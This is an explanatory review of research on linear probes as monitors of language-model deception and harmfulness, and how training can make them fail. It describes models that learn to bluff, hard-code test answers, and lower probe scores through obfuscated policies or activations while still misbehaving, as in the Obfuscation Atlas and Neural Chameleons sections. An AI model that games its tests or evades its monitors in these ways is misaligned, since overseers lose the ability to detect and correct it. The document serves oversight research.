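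Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to read the true answer from the model's activations. They later ran it unchanged on ten models that had learned to bluff. It still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. However, the scores for puzzles where the statement didn't follow had moved towards the scores for puzzles where it did. At the original threshold, the probe gave the wrong answer for 55% to 98% of the first group. In runs that ended with an honest model, the same probe and threshold were right 91% to 99.6% of the time.

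A misuse monitor could fail in the same way. Suppose the highest token score is about 6 in harmful texts and about 1 in harmless ones, and the threshold is 4. If training lowers the harmful texts' scores to 3 and leaves the others alone, the probe still ranks every harmful text above every harmless one, but the monitor no longer flags any of them. Lowering the threshold to 2 fixes this. The AUROC is 1 both before and after training, so the developer has to look at the scores themselves to notice the problem. The probe in the puzzle study read only one token position, so its scores were not maximums or averages over several tokens.

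#### Deception probes after ordinary reinforcement learning

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that ordinary training can make a probe unreliable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on programming problems and tested probes for deception, including in runs where the reward did not depend on any probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that these probes had an average AUROC of 0.376 across four models when used outside the domain they were trained on.

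That is worse than guessing, but the standard deviation across the four models was 0.261. The standard error of the average is therefore about 0.13, so the true average could still be 0.5. It is safer to conclude that the probes became unreliable. The large spread also means that one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

The signal was still present in the models. Bottman and Oblomkov note that a probe trained on the programming task and refitted after the models were trained could still separate dishonest code from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. This helps reconcile the Atlas with the result from He and colleagues, whose probes were trained on the kind of harmful request they later had to detect. Fine-tuning changed only how those requests were written. A general deception probe has to carry over to a new task and a changed model at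 once. None of these figures shows what happened to individual peaks.

### Training that uses the monitor's score

A developer might want to train a model against a probe because the probe can detect misbehaviour that isn't visible in the output. But the model could keep misbehaving while improving only its probe score. Whether that happens depends partly on how the developer uses the score in training.

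One way is to make the score part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Typical methods then raise the probability of responses with an above-average reward and lower the probability of the rest. For a response y, the change in the model's weights is roughly proportional to:

(reward of y − average reward) · ∇ log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and ∇ log p(y) is the change in weights that would raise it fastest. The probe's score affects only the number in brackets. Training therefore pushes the model towards writing different text, rather than directly towards writing the same text with different activations.

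The other way is to treat the score as a loss and calculate how each activation would have to change to lower it. Training then pushes the activations in that direction, whether or not the text changes.

#### The Obfuscation Atlas

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the reward version. Their programming task tempts a model to cheat, because it can pass the tests by hard-coding the expected answers without solving the problem. The team added a penalty for high scores from a deception probe and varied its size. They also varied the strength of KL regularisation, which penalises a model for moving away from the probabilities that the original model gave to each response. In outline, the reward looks like this:

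reward = test result − α · probe score − β · log(p(y) / p₀(y))

p₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing y, while α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

The model could end up honest, or it could stay deceptive in one of two ways. With an "obfuscated policy", it writes a kind of deceptive answer that the probe scores lower. With "obfuscated activations", its internal representation changes so that the probe no longer responds to the deceptive text. The researchers found that obfuscated activations came from the general drift of reinforcement learning and appeared with or without the penalty. The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies, as the update rule above would suggest.

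Honest models emerged when both the probe penalty and the KL regularisation were strong enough. An invented example shows why it might take both. Suppose a model can give three answers to a problem:

| Answer | Test result | Probe score | Probability under the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, partly working | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Hard-coded | 1.0 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Hard-coded, with a low probe score | 1.0 | 1 | 0.001 |

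With a weak penalty of α = 0.05 and no KL term, ordinary cheating earns 0.75 and honesty 0.55, so training favours cheating. Raising α to 0.2 cuts ordinary cheating to 0 and honesty to 0.4, but the low-scoring deceptive answer earns 0.8, the highest reward of the three. Adding KL regularisation with β = 0.1 makes honesty the better-rewarded answer when each is compared at a probability of one half. The rare deceptive answer loses 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.001), or 0.62, and keeps 0.18, while the honest answer loses 0.05 and keeps 0.35.

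KL regularisation would do little to discourage deceptive answers with low probe scores if the original model often produced them. Strong regularisation also limits how much the model can learn from the task.

Other work partly supports the idea that using a probe's score in the reward does less damage than using it in the loss. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a finding by Fel and colleagues (2026) that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable afterwards, even when training uses its score, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. But a reward based on probes can also fail quickly. *PAIR* (2026) used frozen probes to reward AI agents in multi-turn conversations. At a very small learning rate, the model didn't learn to fool the probes within 500 training steps. At every larger rate the researchers tried, starting at about three times the small one, the reward reached its ceiling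 within 100 steps and, whatever the cause, could no longer separate good behaviour from bad.

None of these results compares peaks with averages. The most direct comparison is still Gupta and Jenner's, in which the trained models evaded monitors that use a mean far more often than monitors that use a maximum or attention.

#### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich and institutes in Tübingen, tested the loss version. The team started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, whose developer never trained it to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. In each training step, the model wrote responses, a probe scored every token of them, and training adjusted the model to lower the scores. With a single linear probe, the loss is:

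loss = average over response tokens of max(0, 1 + zₜ) + β · KL

A token adds nothing to the loss once its score is −1 or lower. The KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless conversations, so it preserves general ability but not the harmful responses.

The loss is an average over tokens, but high scores affect it more than they affect the mean score. Suppose 95 tokens of a response score −3 and five score 4. The mean score is −2.65, which looks harmless. In the loss, the 95 low tokens contribute nothing and the five high ones contribute 5 each, for an average of 0.25. Low scores can't cancel high ones, so training keeps pushing the high scores down until every peak is gone. This does not, however, test a monitor that uses the maximum score.

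The team compared frozen probes with probes that it refitted to the model's current activations after each step. It used either one linear probe or a group of 16 non-linear ones, where any of the 16 can flag a token. The table gives the harmfulness of the responses to 40 harmful requests that played no part in training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Before training | One probe, frozen | One probe, updated | 16 probes, frozen | 16 probes, updated |
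|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The models changed their behaviour when the probes were updated, but with frozen probes they remained largely harmful even though the probe part of the loss fell to zero. For comparison, the ordinary version of Llama 3 8B, which refuses harmful requests, scored 0.09. Discarding the probes and training new ones after every step also worked, so the key was keeping the probes up to date with the model.

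The improved models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced broken text, and broken text made up a large share of Mistral's responses. A low harmfulness score therefore partly reflects damage to the responses. The models kept at least 95% of their original performance on standard tests of general ability, because the team chose only among versions that met that condition.

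The results on honesty look better. The team trained Qwen3 14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts that pressure a model to contradict what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones, and the responses stayed coherent. The team picked the version that did best on these same prompts, which inflates the figures somewhat. With only 100 prompts, the differences between the three probe setups may also be due to chance.

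#### A fresh probe still works

The team fitted new linear probes to the finished models to test critics' worry that training against probes ruins probes for monitoring. For harmfulness, the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes also reached 0.85 to 0.90 on the harmful models that had evaded the frozen probes.

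The frozen probe failed because the activations for harmful and harmless responses shifted together, lowering both sets of scores until the harmful ones fell below the probe's fixed threshold. Setting a new threshold from the current harmless scores might have recovered some detection, though the study doesn't report how much. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training as they adapted to the changing model.

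An AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 is still too low for monitoring mass traffic, before or after training. The researchers also caution that their robustness tests didn't include attackers who adapt to the training.

In one example from the study, a trained model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a dessert recipe. A freshly fitted probe gave the response a low average score but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The peak had survived the training even though the response was now harmless, so a monitor that used the maximum might raise a false alarm. A lasting peak therefore doesn't prove that a probe still detects harm, although a single example can't show how often this happens.

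### A habit that appears only in some situations

*Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can learn to lower their monitor scores under some conditions and not others, and that this behavior sharply reduces the recall of monitors not used in the training. The team averaged the token scores over each response, so the experiments don't directly test a monitor that uses the maximum.

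The result is a deliberate worst case, and it doesn't mean that models develop this habit by themselves.

#### A situational failure that looks like hiding

A probe can also fail in particular situations even when the model hides nothing from it. Jayabahu studied a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and then a speaker asks for it. Through rewards, the model learned to tell the truth to an "ally" and lie to a "rival". After training, a version of Gemma 2 9B lied to every rival in the test.

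Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true value on conversations with allies and ran it on conversations with rivals, where its AUROC was 0.006. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still there. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to conceal the truth whenever it lied.

The problem was the probe's training data. With an ally, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe can learn either one and get every example right. With a rival they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the answer ranks the conversations almost perfectly backwards, giving an AUROC of 0.006. If the information had been missing, the AUROC would have been near 0.5.

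This might explain some of the poor results for deception probes after reinforcement learning, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that it does. The game is very simple, and its prompt states the secret value, so the probe may just read a copy of it. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples. Both probes read only the position just before the one-letter answer, so neither took a maximum or an average of scores across tokens.

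Refitting a probe can even cause the problem. Jayabahu gave one Llama 3.1 8B model 14 different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights, and fitted a new probe on the ally conversations for each instruction. The new probes' AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe, fitted under another instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. Under one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally conversations.

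A developer who retrains a probe after every model update should therefore keep the old one and compare the two. If they agree on ordinary texts but disagree on texts where the model has a reason to deceive, at least one of them is probably detecting the wrong thing. The lasting fix is to include such texts, correctly labelled, in the probe's training data. That is easy in a game with a known secret, but much harder when nobody knows which situations lead the model to deceive.
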